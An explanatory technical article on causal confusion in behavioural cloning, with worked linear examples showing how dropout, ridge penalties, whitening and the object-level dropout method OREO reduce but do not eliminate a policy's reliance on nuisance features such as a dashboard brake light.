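# Regularization against spurious correlations in policy learning, and why it reduces the problem without removing it

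## What is a spurious correlation in policy learning, and why does it cause failures?

A policy is a function that takes an agent's observation, such as a camera image or a short list of measurements, and returns an action. The agent may be a car, a robot arm or a program that plays a video game. Engineers usually fit the policy to data, often from a human or machine expert that already does the task well. In this setting, a spurious correlation is a pattern in the data that links a feature of the observation to the expert's action, even though the feature doesn't influence that action. A policy can learn to rely on this pattern, and it then fails when the pattern no longer holds.

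The simplest way to fit a policy to expert data is behavioural cloning. One records pairs of observation and expert action, then trains the policy by supervised learning to predict the second from the first. For video games, where the actions form a fixed list, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, minimize the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. Averaged over N recorded pairs, this loss is

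L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

where π(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action aᵢ that the expert took on observing oᵢ. If the policy gives that action a probability of 0.9, the pair adds about 0.11 to the sum; at a probability of 0.1 it adds about 2.30. The loss falls whenever the policy predicts the expert better, and it makes no difference to the loss which features the prediction uses.

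### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment in which two neural networks with the same architecture learn to drive by behavioural cloning. Model A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, and model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but on the road model B drives well and model A does not. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake, and model A has learned to brake only when the light is on.

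The expert's action depends on some features of the observation, called causes, such as a pedestrian in the road. A nuisance feature correlates with the expert's action in the training data without influencing it. The brake light is a nuisance feature. It correlates with braking because it shows what the driver did a moment ago, and a driver who was braking then is usually still braking now. In de Haan and colleagues' causal diagram, the previous situation and the previous action together affect both the causes and the nuisance features in the present observation, so the nuisance features also correlate with the present action.

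The resulting failure has several names. De Haan and colleagues used "causal misidentification" in their text and "causal confusion" in their title, and the second became the common name. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also lists "causal delusion" and the "latching problem". *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen et al., 2020) uses "copycat problem" for the case where the nuisance feature is the agent's own previous action.

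Nuisance features also occur when nobody adds them deliberately. Park and colleagues trained policies on the Atari game Pong, whose screen displays the score. The policy trained on ordinary screens played badly when they blanked out the score. The policy trained on blanked screens played well on both kinds, so the first policy had relied on the score even though the game can be learned without it. In robotics, *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that is meant to reach for a cup but infers the cup's position from a bowl that stood near it in the demonstrations.

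### Why the harm is greater than in ordinary prediction

*CIVIL* uses linear regression to show that a model can put weight on the wrong inputs and still give the right outputs, as long as the inputs stay correlated as they were in training. In much of supervised learning, this does no harm because the test data come from the same source as the training data. A photograph classifier's mistakes, for example, do not affect which photographs it sees next.

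A policy's actions change its next observation, and a brake light example shows how much that matters. Suppose a recording has ten frames per second, and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. Each minute then has 600 frames, 30 of them with the brake on. Consider the rule "brake if the light is on", where the light shows the action of the previous frame. On the recording, this rule errs twice a minute, on the first frame of braking and on the first frame after release, so it is 99.7% accurate. When the rule drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the car does not brake, the light stays off, and the car never brakes. On the road, the rule therefore behaves exactly like "never brake", which is 95% accurate on the same recording.

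Real policies use a mix of cues and sometimes brake by mistake. The feedback loop can then run in the opposite direction, toward too much braking. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that wrongly brakes once at a yellow light. That braking becomes part of the next input, where it predicts more braking, so the car keeps braking.

Such loops are a severe case of a more general problem with cloned policies. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, pointed out that a learner's first mistake can lead to observations unlike any in the expert's data, where further mistakes are more likely. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, and a run lasts T steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, one would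 expect about Tε of them. Because each mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, the worst-case total grows as T²ε. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 100. The larger figure is an upper bound, and many cloned policies do far better. But a policy that relies on its own previous action can easily come close to it, since every mistake directly corrupts the feature its next decision depends on.

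Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. For a photograph classifier, it comes from an external change, such as a new camera position or different weather, whereas a cloned policy causes it through its own actions as soon as it takes over from the expert.

### Robustness as a matter of intervention

To say precisely what a policy ought to do about nuisance features, researchers borrow the idea of an intervention from the theory of causation. To intervene on a feature is to set it to a chosen value, whatever would normally have determined it, and to leave the rest of the system alone. The notation is do(·). Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, write S for the causes and T for everything else in the scene that might correlate with the right action, and define a policy π as robust if

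P(π(o) | do(S = s, T = t)) = P(π(o) | do(S = s, T = t′))

for every s, t and t′. In the car, one would keep the road exactly as it is, switch the dashboard light on and off by hand, and check that the policy's action stays the same.

A good policy has to ignore the nuisance features and still respond correctly to the causes. Robustness alone is not enough because, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues note, a policy that always returns the same action is perfectly robust. A policy that never brakes, for example, meets the definition of robustness.

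*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states a similar ideal without the do(·), as P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), meaning that once the causal feature u is given, the shortcut feature v should make no difference to the action a. This condition is hard to check from recordings. Frames in which the road requires braking and the light is off are very rare in expert data, two a minute or fewer in the arithmetic above, so the recordings provide almost no evidence of what the action should be in those frames. An intervention produces them on demand. De Haan and colleagues observe that if one could set the light and watch the expert, it would be clear at once that the expert ignores it. Their remedy uses interventions of this general kind to search for the causes.

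They also measured how little the recordings show about which features cause the expert's actions. MountainCar is a small control problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They added the previous action to its state as a third variable and computed how many bits of information each variable carries about the expert's next action. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action, a nuisance feature, carried 0.654. Ranking features by how well they predict the expert would therefore have put the previous action above one of the causes. Conditioning on the previous state and action, a standard statistical correction, did not help. All three figures fell below 0.03 bits, as if nothing in the state influenced the expert, because the car's present state follows almost entirely from its past and so adds almost no information.

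### The confounded benchmarks

To study the failure under controlled conditions, de Haan and colleagues built test environments, called confounded environments in later work, that deliberately include a nuisance feature. They used MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). In the confounded versions of MountainCar and Hopper, the state includes the previous action at a position unknown to the learner. The comparison versions put random noise there instead, so that both inputs have the same size. The confounded Atari games show the previous action as a small white digit in the lower left of the frame, and the comparison versions leave the frame unchanged. Both versions of each environment used the same networks and demonstrations.

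Every policy predicted the expert almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations, with a validation error near zero. When the policies were run, those trained on the original observations earned rewards that rose towards the expert's level as the number of demonstrations grew. Those trained on the confounded observations either needed many more demonstrations to reach that level or never reached it. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower validation loss than the original policy but earned less reward, so choosing between them by validation loss would have selected the worse player.

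Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal reading of these results. They argue that a confounder, strictly speaking, is a hidden common cause, whereas here the previous state and action are recorded and available to use. With unlimited data covering every situation, they say, behavioural cloning would recover the expert's policy. On their account, the failure comes from finite data or from a class of policies too narrow to contain the expert's, and the policy relies on a feature that predicts the expert's actions very well in the demonstrations but becomes unreliable in use. The tasks in which the confounded policies caught up after more demonstrations fit this account. In practice, though, more demonstrations help less than it suggests, because an expert who drives well seldom visits the situations that a bad imitator gets into. Both sides agree that the policy relies on a feature whose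 link to the right action breaks in use, which is the point that matters for regularization.

### The same pattern in driving

The digit in the corner of the game is artificial, but de Haan and colleagues found the same symptom in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames, with the game's own navigation system as the expert. The policies received a front camera image and an overhead view of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead view also showed the path the car had just taken. Wang and colleagues tested each policy at eight locations absent from the training data.

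| Overhead view | Own past path shown | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | no | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel | yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North-up | no | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North-up | yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first two rows. Wang and colleagues use "perplexity" to mean the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which is also the cloning loss. When the policy could see its own past path, it predicted the expert's actions better (perplexity of 0.834, against 0.989 without it), but it drove only about half as far before the game had to intervene (144.92 against 268.95) and collided nearly twice as often (6.49 against 3.38).

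The collision counts vary widely, at 6.49 ± 5.72 and 3.38 ± 2.55, so they are weak evidence on their own. But the same pattern appears on every measure in the north-up view, which makes chance a poor explanation. The results fit causal confusion well, but they don't prove that the policy relies on the previous action. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to behavioural cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data, and nobody in either paper altered the drawn path by hand to check whether the policy's action followed it.

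Together with Pong, they show that held-out accuracy cannot reveal this fault. Held-out demonstrations come from the same expert as the training data, so the nuisance feature still accompanies the right action, and a policy that exploits it scores well. The fault appears only when the policy acts for itself or when someone deliberately breaks the correlation.

Newer and larger policies still have this problem. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave a two-armed robot four tasks that require memory to do properly, and compared policies that received past camera frames with policies that received only the present one. The past frames helped on two tasks and hurt on the other two, and average success was 12.8% with them and 14.4% without them. In a task with marshmallows, the policy with past frames sometimes made the motion of dropping a handful into the bowl when its gripper was empty,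 as if replaying a demonstration.

The same team examined held-out accuracy in a simulated task where the robot types a seven-digit password. They added a training loss that rewarded the network for representing how many buttons it had pressed so far, which the task requires it to track. Accuracy on that count improved on unseen expert runs, but on the policy's own runs it fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from about 56% to 19%. Accuracy measured on expert runs can therefore mislead even when it measures the right quantity. Spurious correlations also affect policies outside memory tasks. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), on robot policies that follow spoken or written instructions, describes reliance on cues such as viewpoint and background as still prevalent.

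The demonstrations contain few frames that would distinguish the pedestrian from the brake light, so many policies fit them with similar cloning losses. A regularizer is a penalty, random masking or a constraint added to training to change which of those policies training produces. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use the penalty form, which minimizes the cloning loss plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how much the penalty counts.

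## What does a regularizer change in the policy that is learned?

A policy with only two inputs shows how a regularizer changes the result of training, and a reader can check every figure by hand.

Suppose a car has to follow a winding road. Let s be the correct steering angle, positive to the left, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expert always steers at s. The policy receives two inputs. A camera measures the bend of the road as x = s + noise, with noise variance 1. A dial showing where the driver held the wheel a moment ago reads z = s + noise, with noise variance 0.1. The two noises are independent of each other and of s. The bend of the road causes the expert's steering. The dial is a nuisance feature because the expert never looks at it.

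The policy steers at w_x x + w_z z, and training picks the two weights that minimize the average squared difference from s. The averages it needs are E[x²] = 2, E[z²] = 1.1, and E[xz] = E[xs] = E[zs] = 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

2 w_x + w_z = 1
w_x + 1.1 w_z = 1

with the solution w_x = 0.083 and w_z = 0.833. The dial gets ten times the weight of the camera, simply because its noise variance is a tenth of the camera's. The training error is 0.083.

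More demonstrations would not help, since these averages already assume unlimited data. The camera is too noisy for any policy to match the expert exactly, and even the best-fitting policy relies on the dial.

Now let the dial fail, so that z still varies as much as before but has nothing to do with s or x. The error in use is then

1 − 2w_x + 2w_x² + 1.1w_z²

which comes to 1.61 for the least-squares policy. Holding the wheel straight, with both weights at zero, has an error of 1.00, so the policy that fits the demonstrations best is worse than not steering at all. A policy that uses the camera alone, with w_x = 0.5, has an error of 0.50 both in training and in use. Least squares doesn't choose it because its training error is six times as high.

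### Dropout as a penalty

Dropout is a form of random masking. In the version that masks inputs, training sets each input to zero with probability p and otherwise multiplies it by 1/(1 − p), so that its average stays the same. Write mᵢ for the random multiplier on input i. It has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p). For any one training example, the expected squared error is the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output. Because the masks are independent, the variances add up, and

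E[(s − Σ wᵢmᵢxᵢ)²] = (s − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

Averaged over the data, the last term becomes p/(1 − p) times the sum of wᵢ²E[xᵢ²]. Masking the inputs at random is therefore the same as adding a penalty on the weights. The penalty's coefficient, p/(1 − p), is 1 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.9.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, proved a more general version for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. They note that in linear regression, dropout amounts to ridge regression on inputs first scaled to the same size. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, a penalty also called L2 regularization or weight decay. They also show that the dropout penalty does not depend on the labels, which for a policy are the expert's actions. It depends on the sizes of the weights and inputs, and does not distinguish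 a cause from a nuisance feature.

### What dropout does to the two weights

In the steering example, dropout multiplies the 2 and the 1.1 in the equations by 1/(1 − p) and leaves everything else alone. At p = 0.5 they become

4 w_x + w_z = 1
w_x + 2.2 w_z = 1

and the weights are 0.154 and 0.385. The table gives the results for several policies, with training error measured on unmasked inputs.

| Policy | Weight on camera (x) | Weight on dial (z) | Ratio of z to x | Training error | Error in use |
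|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.083 | 0.833 | 10 | 0.083 | 1.61 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.385 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Dropout, p = 0.7 | 0.114 | 0.242 | 2.1 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Dropout, p = 0.9 | 0.046 | 0.087 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Camera alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No steering | 0 | 0 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ratio falls quickly at first and then hardly moves. Under heavy dropout, both inputs are seldom present at once, so each weight becomes proportional to what that input would get if it were the only one. The dial alone would get 1/1.1 and the camera alone 1/2. The ratio therefore tends to 1.82 as p approaches 1, and no drop probability brings it to zero. Dropout can only move the weights toward how well each input predicts the expert by itself, and the dial is the better predictor.

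The error in use is lowest, at about 0.86, when p is near 0.7, which removes roughly two thirds of the gap between least squares and the camera-only policy. This gain doesn't come only from weaker steering, because scaling down both least-squares weights by a common factor, which keeps their ratio at 10, never brings the error below 0.99. But 0.86 is still not far from the 1.00 that a car gets by driving straight ahead.

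Choosing p is also difficult. Training error rises with every increase in p, and with unlimited data the error on held-out demonstrations equals the training error. An engineer who tunes p on held-out demonstrations would therefore choose p = 0, the setting in the table that performs worst in use. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, reached a similar conclusion for a model in which a hidden common cause affects both the inputs and the target. Ridge regression and the lasso, which penalizes the absolute values of the weights, can both reduce the resulting error even with infinite data. But cross-validation can't be used to set the strength of the penalty, because the held-out data contain the same confounding. Janzing instead estimates the strength of the confounding, and asks readers not to quote the result without its strong assumptions. *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal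 Learning* (2022) found, in another linear model, that the best penalty for causal error rises with the strength of confounding. When the causal signal dominates, that penalty can be zero or negative, even if the best penalty for prediction is positive.

### Uniform and targeted regularizers

Dropout as described here is a uniform regularizer because it applies one rule to every input. The object-level dropout in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, which masks whole objects at random, is also uniform. A targeted regularizer would mask only the dial.

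*The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) analyses versions of dropout in which each weight has its own keep probability α. In linear regression, each weight gets a penalty of scale 1/α − 1, which is the p/(1 − p) from above, set separately for each input. If training masks the dial half the time and never masks the camera, the weights are 0.353 on the camera and 0.294 on the dial, and the error in use is 0.64, well below the error at any uniform dropout rate. Masking the dial 90% of the time lowers the error to 0.504, and always masking it gives 0.50, the same as the camera-only policy.

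This requires someone to know that the dial is the nuisance feature, which the demonstrations do not reveal. If the engineer mistakenly always masks the camera instead, the policy puts a weight of 0.909 on the dial, and its error in use is 1.91, worse than with no regularizer. Its training error is 0.091, barely above the 0.083 of least squares, so the training figures would not reveal the mistake. An engineer who compared the two masks by training error would prefer the wrong one, because masking the dial raises that error to 0.50.

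A penalty can also target a feature unintentionally because of the units it is measured in. Ordinary ridge regression penalizes w_x² + w_z² without rescaling the inputs. With a penalty of 1, the dial's weight is 1.8 times the camera's, and the error in use is 0.83. If the dial reports the same angle in units that make its numbers ten times larger, a weight one-tenth the size has the same effect on the output and incurs a hundredth of the penalty. In the original units, the dial's weight is then 18 times the camera's, and the error in use is 1.72. Least squares has an error of 1.61, so here a standard regularizer has increased the reliance it was supposed to reduce. If the dial's numbers are ten times smaller instead, the ratio is 0.02 and the error is 0.56.

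*Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) proves that, in ridge regression with a core feature and an environment feature, shrinking the scale of the environment feature has no effect as the penalty goes to zero, so rescaling works only in combination with a penalty. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that in linear classifiers an L2 penalty most strongly penalizes directions in which the data vary little, and so favours features with large variance. They argue that spurious features tend to have large variance. Dropout avoids this problem because its penalty already includes E[xᵢ²], and Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, proved that its independence of input scale extends to deep networks.

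Engineers often combine both kinds of regularizer, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an improvement. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tested methods that use masks over the nuisance regions of the training examples. For four of them, accuracy changed with the strength of ordinary weight decay but not with the share of examples that had masks. For another method, weight decay made no difference, and accuracy collapsed only when no examples had masks. A good result from a method that uses masks is therefore not enough to show that the masks produced it.

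### When shrinkage creates reliance

So far the uniform penalty has helped, apart from the problem with the units. If the car instead has a perfect camera, so that x = s exactly, and the dial has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with x, least squares gives the camera a weight of 1 and the dial a weight of 0. The policy ignores the dial, so it is unaffected when the dial fails.

Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5 changes the equations to

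1.5 w_x + 0.9 w_z = 1
0.9 w_x + 1.5 w_z = 0.9

and the weights to 0.48 on the camera and 0.31 on the dial. When the dial fails, the error is 0.37, where before it was zero. Because both inputs have variance 1, dropout at p = 1/3 does exactly the same. The reason is that the penalty squares the weights, so two moderate weights cost less than one large weight. The dial is a close substitute for the camera, and spreading the steering over both is cheap.

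For a correlation ρ and a penalty λ, the dial's weight is λρ/((1 + λ)² − ρ²). This is zero without a penalty. With ρ = 0.9, it peaks at 0.313 when λ is about 0.44, then declines as the penalty drives both weights to zero. The ratio of the dial's weight to the camera's keeps rising towards 0.9 as λ grows. Heavy dropout had the same effect with the noisy camera, moving each weight towards what its input would get by itself. That lowered the ratio from 10 towards 1.82, whereas with the perfect camera the ratio rises from 0 towards 0.9. Whether uniform shrinkage reduces reliance on a nuisance feature or creates it depends on the weights in the unpenalized fit.

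In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyze the perfect-camera case with many input variables. They split each input into a core part and a spurious part, each made of d numbers, and the label depends only on the core part and some noise. To measure how much a model relies on the spurious part, they replace the core part with an unrelated one, as if pasting a truck over the boat in a picture of the sea, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. A model that ignores the spurious part scores zero. In the steering example, the score is 0.9 times the dial's weight, which is 0.28 for the ridge policy.

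They prove that this covariance is zero on average over the label noise when there is no penalty and enough data for a unique solution. With a ridge penalty it is generally not zero, and they derive a formula for it. The covariance grows with λ at first, then falls back toward zero when λ is so large that the model's outputs are close to zero. It also tends to be larger when the spurious part correlates strongly with the core part, and when the spurious part varies mostly along a few directions, which is how they formalize a "simple" background.

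A moderate penalty improves prediction on held-out data because real data are finite and noisy. They prove that the best λ for held-out prediction lies in a range where reliance on the spurious part is positive and still increasing with λ. The proof assumes that the examples sufficiently outnumber the inputs and that the core inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance. Someone who tunes the penalty by held-out error therefore accepts some reliance on the spurious part in exchange for better prediction. In their experiments on coloured digits, the error and the reliance followed the same pattern.

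The proofs for linear regression assume Gaussian inputs, labels that are linear in the core part, and a model that sees the core part without noise. The last assumption matters most for applying the result to policies. With a noisy camera, the policy puts a weight of 0.833 on the dial even without a penalty, so the penalty is not the only cause of this reliance. Whether a real policy sees the core part without noise has to be tested, and the answer probably differs between a clean game screen and a car in fog.

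Even with a perfect cause, ridge regression can help when the nuisance feature has very little variance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies linear probes, simple models that predict a quantity from a neural network's internal activations. In a finite sample, a direction that barely varies can still have a small covariance with the target by chance. Least squares in effect divides the covariance by the variance, so it can give such a direction a very large weight, which ridge regression shrinks. This is consistent with Bombari and Mondelli, whose result for the unpenalized case is an average in which such chance effects cancel.

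Holstege and colleagues propose whitening, which means rescaling and decorrelating the inputs before applying the penalty. In both steering examples, ridge regression on whitened inputs divides every least-squares weight by 1 + λ, so the ratio between the weights doesn't change. With the perfect camera, the dial keeps its weight of zero. With the noisy camera, the ratio stays at 10, so whitening doesn't bring the improvement that dropout does. This is consistent with their theorem that, after whitening, the weight on the spurious feature tends to a value that is zero only if the core feature has no noise. In their simulation, where that noise is small, their formula gives 0.97 for the core feature and, on the same scale, 0.02 for the spurious one. Whitening removes the reliance that the penalty creates, and it can be applied without knowing which feature is spurious.

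### Reliance and wrong decisions

Steering is continuous, but many policies choose from a short list of actions, so a nuisance feature can have some weight without ever changing the choice. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses the smallest possible case, with two signals that each read +1 or −1 and a choice between two actions. If the cause always matches the right action, logistic regression with any ridge penalty gives the shortcut a positive weight, but always a smaller one than it gives the cause. The policy therefore chooses correctly whatever the shortcut reads, which shows that reliance created by shrinkage can be harmless.

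The result is much less reassuring when the cause is noisy. Suppose the cause matches the right action 77.5% of the time and the shortcut matches it 90% of the time. Li proves that the shortcut then gets the larger weight at every penalty strength. The policy therefore follows the shortcut whenever the two signals disagree, and the penalty changes the weights without changing any decisions. If the shortcut still matches the right action 85% of the time when the policy is used, following it is better than following the cause, but if it matches only 35% of the time, the policy is wrong in 65% of cases. Li's model is tiny and assumes that the two signals err independently, but it shows that a lower weight on a nuisance feature is not by itself evidence of better behaviour.

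### What the linear example leaves out

Training a deep network without an explicit regularizer usually still shrinks its weights. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input determined the label perfectly, and another, the shortcut, was ten times larger in scale and matched the label 90% of the time. The classifier fitted the training data perfectly but got less than 40% right on test data where the shortcut matched only 10% of the time. When a classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the separating rule with the smallest weights, as it would with a very weak L2 penalty. Because the shortcut is large in scale, a small weight on it is enough to classify most examples, and small weights on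 the noise inputs memorize the rest. Adding an explicit L2 penalty did not solve the problem. Puli and colleagues instead changed the loss to discourage unnecessarily confident predictions, which reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and text tasks.

Bombari and Mondelli found something similar for regression. They analysed a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. When the network has far more hidden units than training examples, its predictions approach those of linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if nobody added one. This implicit penalty depends on how nonlinear the units are. In a simulation with the common tanh unit, it was about 0.05, and the model relied on the spurious part. With a nearly linear unit, it was about 0.005, and the reliance almost vanished. An ordinary two-layer network also clearly relied on the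 spurious part when the penalty was close to zero, although the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Dropout behaves differently in deep networks. Helmbold and Long give an example of a small network with one hidden layer that outputs 0 where the target is 8, a squared error of 64. With a drop probability of 0.5 on the inputs and hidden units, the average error is 54, so the "penalty" is −10 and dropout favours those weights. They find that, in general, the penalty depends on the labels and often doesn't rise steadily with the drop probability. The fall in the ratio from 10 towards 1.82 therefore can't be used to predict how much a given p achieves in a network.

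Wager and colleagues showed that even in logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, dropout puts a smaller penalty on features that are rarely active but allow confident predictions when they are. In their simulation, 50 useful features were each active 4% of the time among 1,000 uninformative ones. On test examples where a useful feature was active, accuracy was 0.73 with dropout and 0.66 with an L2 penalty. The smaller penalty helps when the rare feature is a cause. But a brake light that is on in 5% of frames is also rare and allows confident predictions, so the same formula would give it a small penalty too.

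The linear example also gives the policy its two features, whereas a network has to learn them from pixels. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network trained on data where the true rule combines two inputs and the shortcut is linear. During training, the shortcut competes with the true feature and eventually suppresses it. When a network has barely learned the true feature, a penalty can do little to shift weight onto it from the shortcut.

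Experiments with neural networks nevertheless support the direction of the effect in the noisy-camera case. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added an artificial pattern to a few images of one class in datasets of at least 50,000 images. One to three such images were enough for a network to associate the pattern with the class. L2 regularization and Gaussian noise on the inputs both reduced the effect, while gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, did not. These image classifiers lacked the feedback loop of a policy. The steering example also lacks it, because the failed dial shows random readings instead of the policy's last steering angle, so the single-step error of 0.86 is a poor guide to how far the car gets.

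## How does the object-level dropout of Park et al. work, and what did it achieve?

In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues tested a uniform regularizer called OREO (object-aware regularization) on Atari games, which have the feedback loop that the steering example lacks. In slides about the method, Park and colleagues say that a cloned policy often ends up using only a small region of the image, usually the one where the effect of the expert's action is most noticeable. OREO hides random objects during training so that no single object is always available.

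### Turning an image into codes

OREO finds objects without labels by using a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a network that compresses an image into numbered codes and then reconstructs the image from them.

An encoder first turns the image into a coarse grid of cells, each holding a vector of numbers. The Atari images measure 84 by 84 pixels, and three of the encoder's layers each halve the resolution, which leaves a grid of about ten by ten cells. A codebook holds K = 512 prototype vectors. Each cell takes the number of the prototype nearest to its own vector, so that if hᵢ is the vector in cell i and e_k is prototype k, the code of the cell is

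q(i) = the k that minimizes ‖hᵢ − e_k‖

A decoder d then redraws the image o from the chosen prototypes e. Training minimizes

‖o − d(e)‖² + ‖sg[h] − e‖² + β‖sg[e] − h‖²

where sg[·] marks a quantity that the training step treats as fixed. The first term penalizes errors in the redrawn image. The second moves the prototypes toward the encoder's vectors, and the third, with β = 0.25, keeps those vectors close to the prototypes.

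This stage uses the images from the demonstrations but not the expert's actions. Patches that look alike tend to get the same or similar codes, as the paddles in Pong and the carrots in Gopher do in the visualizations by Park and colleagues. OREO treats a set of patches with the same code as an object, and the code carries no information about whether the expert's action depends on that object.

### Hiding the codes

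The second stage trains the policy by behavioural cloning. For each image and each code k, OREO sets m_k to 0 with probability p (0.5 by default) and to 1 otherwise. Cell i then gets the mask value of its code, Mᵢ = m_q(i).

Suppose a strip of five cells has the codes 7, 7, 12, 7 and 30. If the draw removes only code 12, the mask is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. If it removes only code 7, all three cells with that code are dropped together and the mask is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.

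For one recorded pair of observation o and expert action a, the loss is

L = −log π(a | f(o) ⊙ M / (1 − p))

Here f is an encoder that turns the image into a grid of features, and ⊙ multiplies every feature in a cell by that cell's mask value. Dividing by 1 − p rescales the surviving features, as in ordinary dropout. OREO applies the mask only during training.

The encoder f starts as a copy of the VQ-VAE's encoder and keeps learning along with the policy. The codes come from the original encoder, which stays fixed, so OREO can compute them once before this stage begins. Park et al. report in their appendix that using several masks per image helps slightly, and they use five. Training on 50,000 frames took six hours, compared with three for plain cloning. The trained policy doesn't need the codebook or the masks.

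The mask hides cells of the feature grid rather than pixels, so hiding an object's cells doesn't guarantee that its information is gone. Based on the layer sizes in the appendix, a single cell can draw on a window 70 pixels wide in an image 84 pixels wide, so a neighbouring background cell could carry information about a hidden digit. This leak may be small, because networks usually depend most on the centre of such a window.

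### Why whole objects?

Ordinary dropout decides independently whether to drop each number in the feature grid. Even if it dropped whole cells, each with probability 0.5, an object filling ten cells would disappear completely in only one mask out of 1,024, so the policy can almost always detect the object from what is left. DropBlock, another regularizer in the comparison, drops square blocks of neighbouring features. A block can cover a compact object, but it leaves matching objects elsewhere on the screen visible.

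The penalty from the steering example shows the same difference. With independent draws, dropout adds p/(1 − p) times the sum of wᵢ²xᵢ². When all the cells with code k share one draw, the variance of the output changes and the penalty becomes

p/(1 − p) · Σₖ (Σ wᵢxᵢ)²

where the inner sum runs over the cells with code k. If ten cells all show the reading z and share a total weight of w_z equally, independent draws give a penalty proportional to w_z²z²/10. A shared draw gives w_z²z², the same as if the reading filled one cell.

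The table applies this to the noisy camera and the dial at p = 0.5. Least squares had an error in use of 1.61.

| Cells showing the camera reading | Cells showing the dial reading | What the mask hides | Total weight on camera | Total weight on dial | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Single cells | 0.055 | 0.781 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 1 | Single cells | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.68 |
| Any number | Any number | Whole objects | 0.154 | 0.385 | 0.90 |

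Masking single cells barely helps when the nuisance feature is large. It works better than masking objects when the nuisance feature is small and the cause is large, because the penalty then falls mainly on the nuisance feature. Masking objects removes the effect of size in both cases, so its advantage over masking cells depends on how large each feature is in the scene.

### The four mask patterns

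Suppose the picture has one code for the cause, such as a pedestrian, and one for the nuisance feature, such as a brake light. At p = 0.5, each of the four possible combinations of kept and dropped codes occurs a quarter of the time.

| Cause | Nuisance feature | Share of masks | What the policy can use to predict the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 1/4 | Both |
| Visible | Hidden | 1/4 | The cause |
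| Hidden | Visible | 1/4 | The nuisance feature |
| Hidden | Hidden | 1/4 | Neither, only how often the expert takes each action |

OREO's benefit comes from the quarter of masks in which only the cause, the pedestrian, is visible. In plain cloning, the pedestrian never appears without the light's usual reading, so a policy can reach a low loss while learning little about pedestrians. Under OREO, that policy has a higher loss because it does poorly when the light is masked.

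But in another quarter of the masks only the light is visible, and braking in response to it lowers the loss, so OREO directly trains this response. When the policy is deployed, both objects are visible, and the part of the policy that responds to the light is still active. In the steering example, where each input has its own code, these four mask patterns give the same weights as dropout did earlier, 0.154 on the camera and 0.385 on the dial.

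Changing p doesn't remove this symmetry. A higher p makes the patterns with only one feature visible more common relative to the pattern with both visible, but the cause and the nuisance feature still each appear alone with the same probability, p(1 − p).

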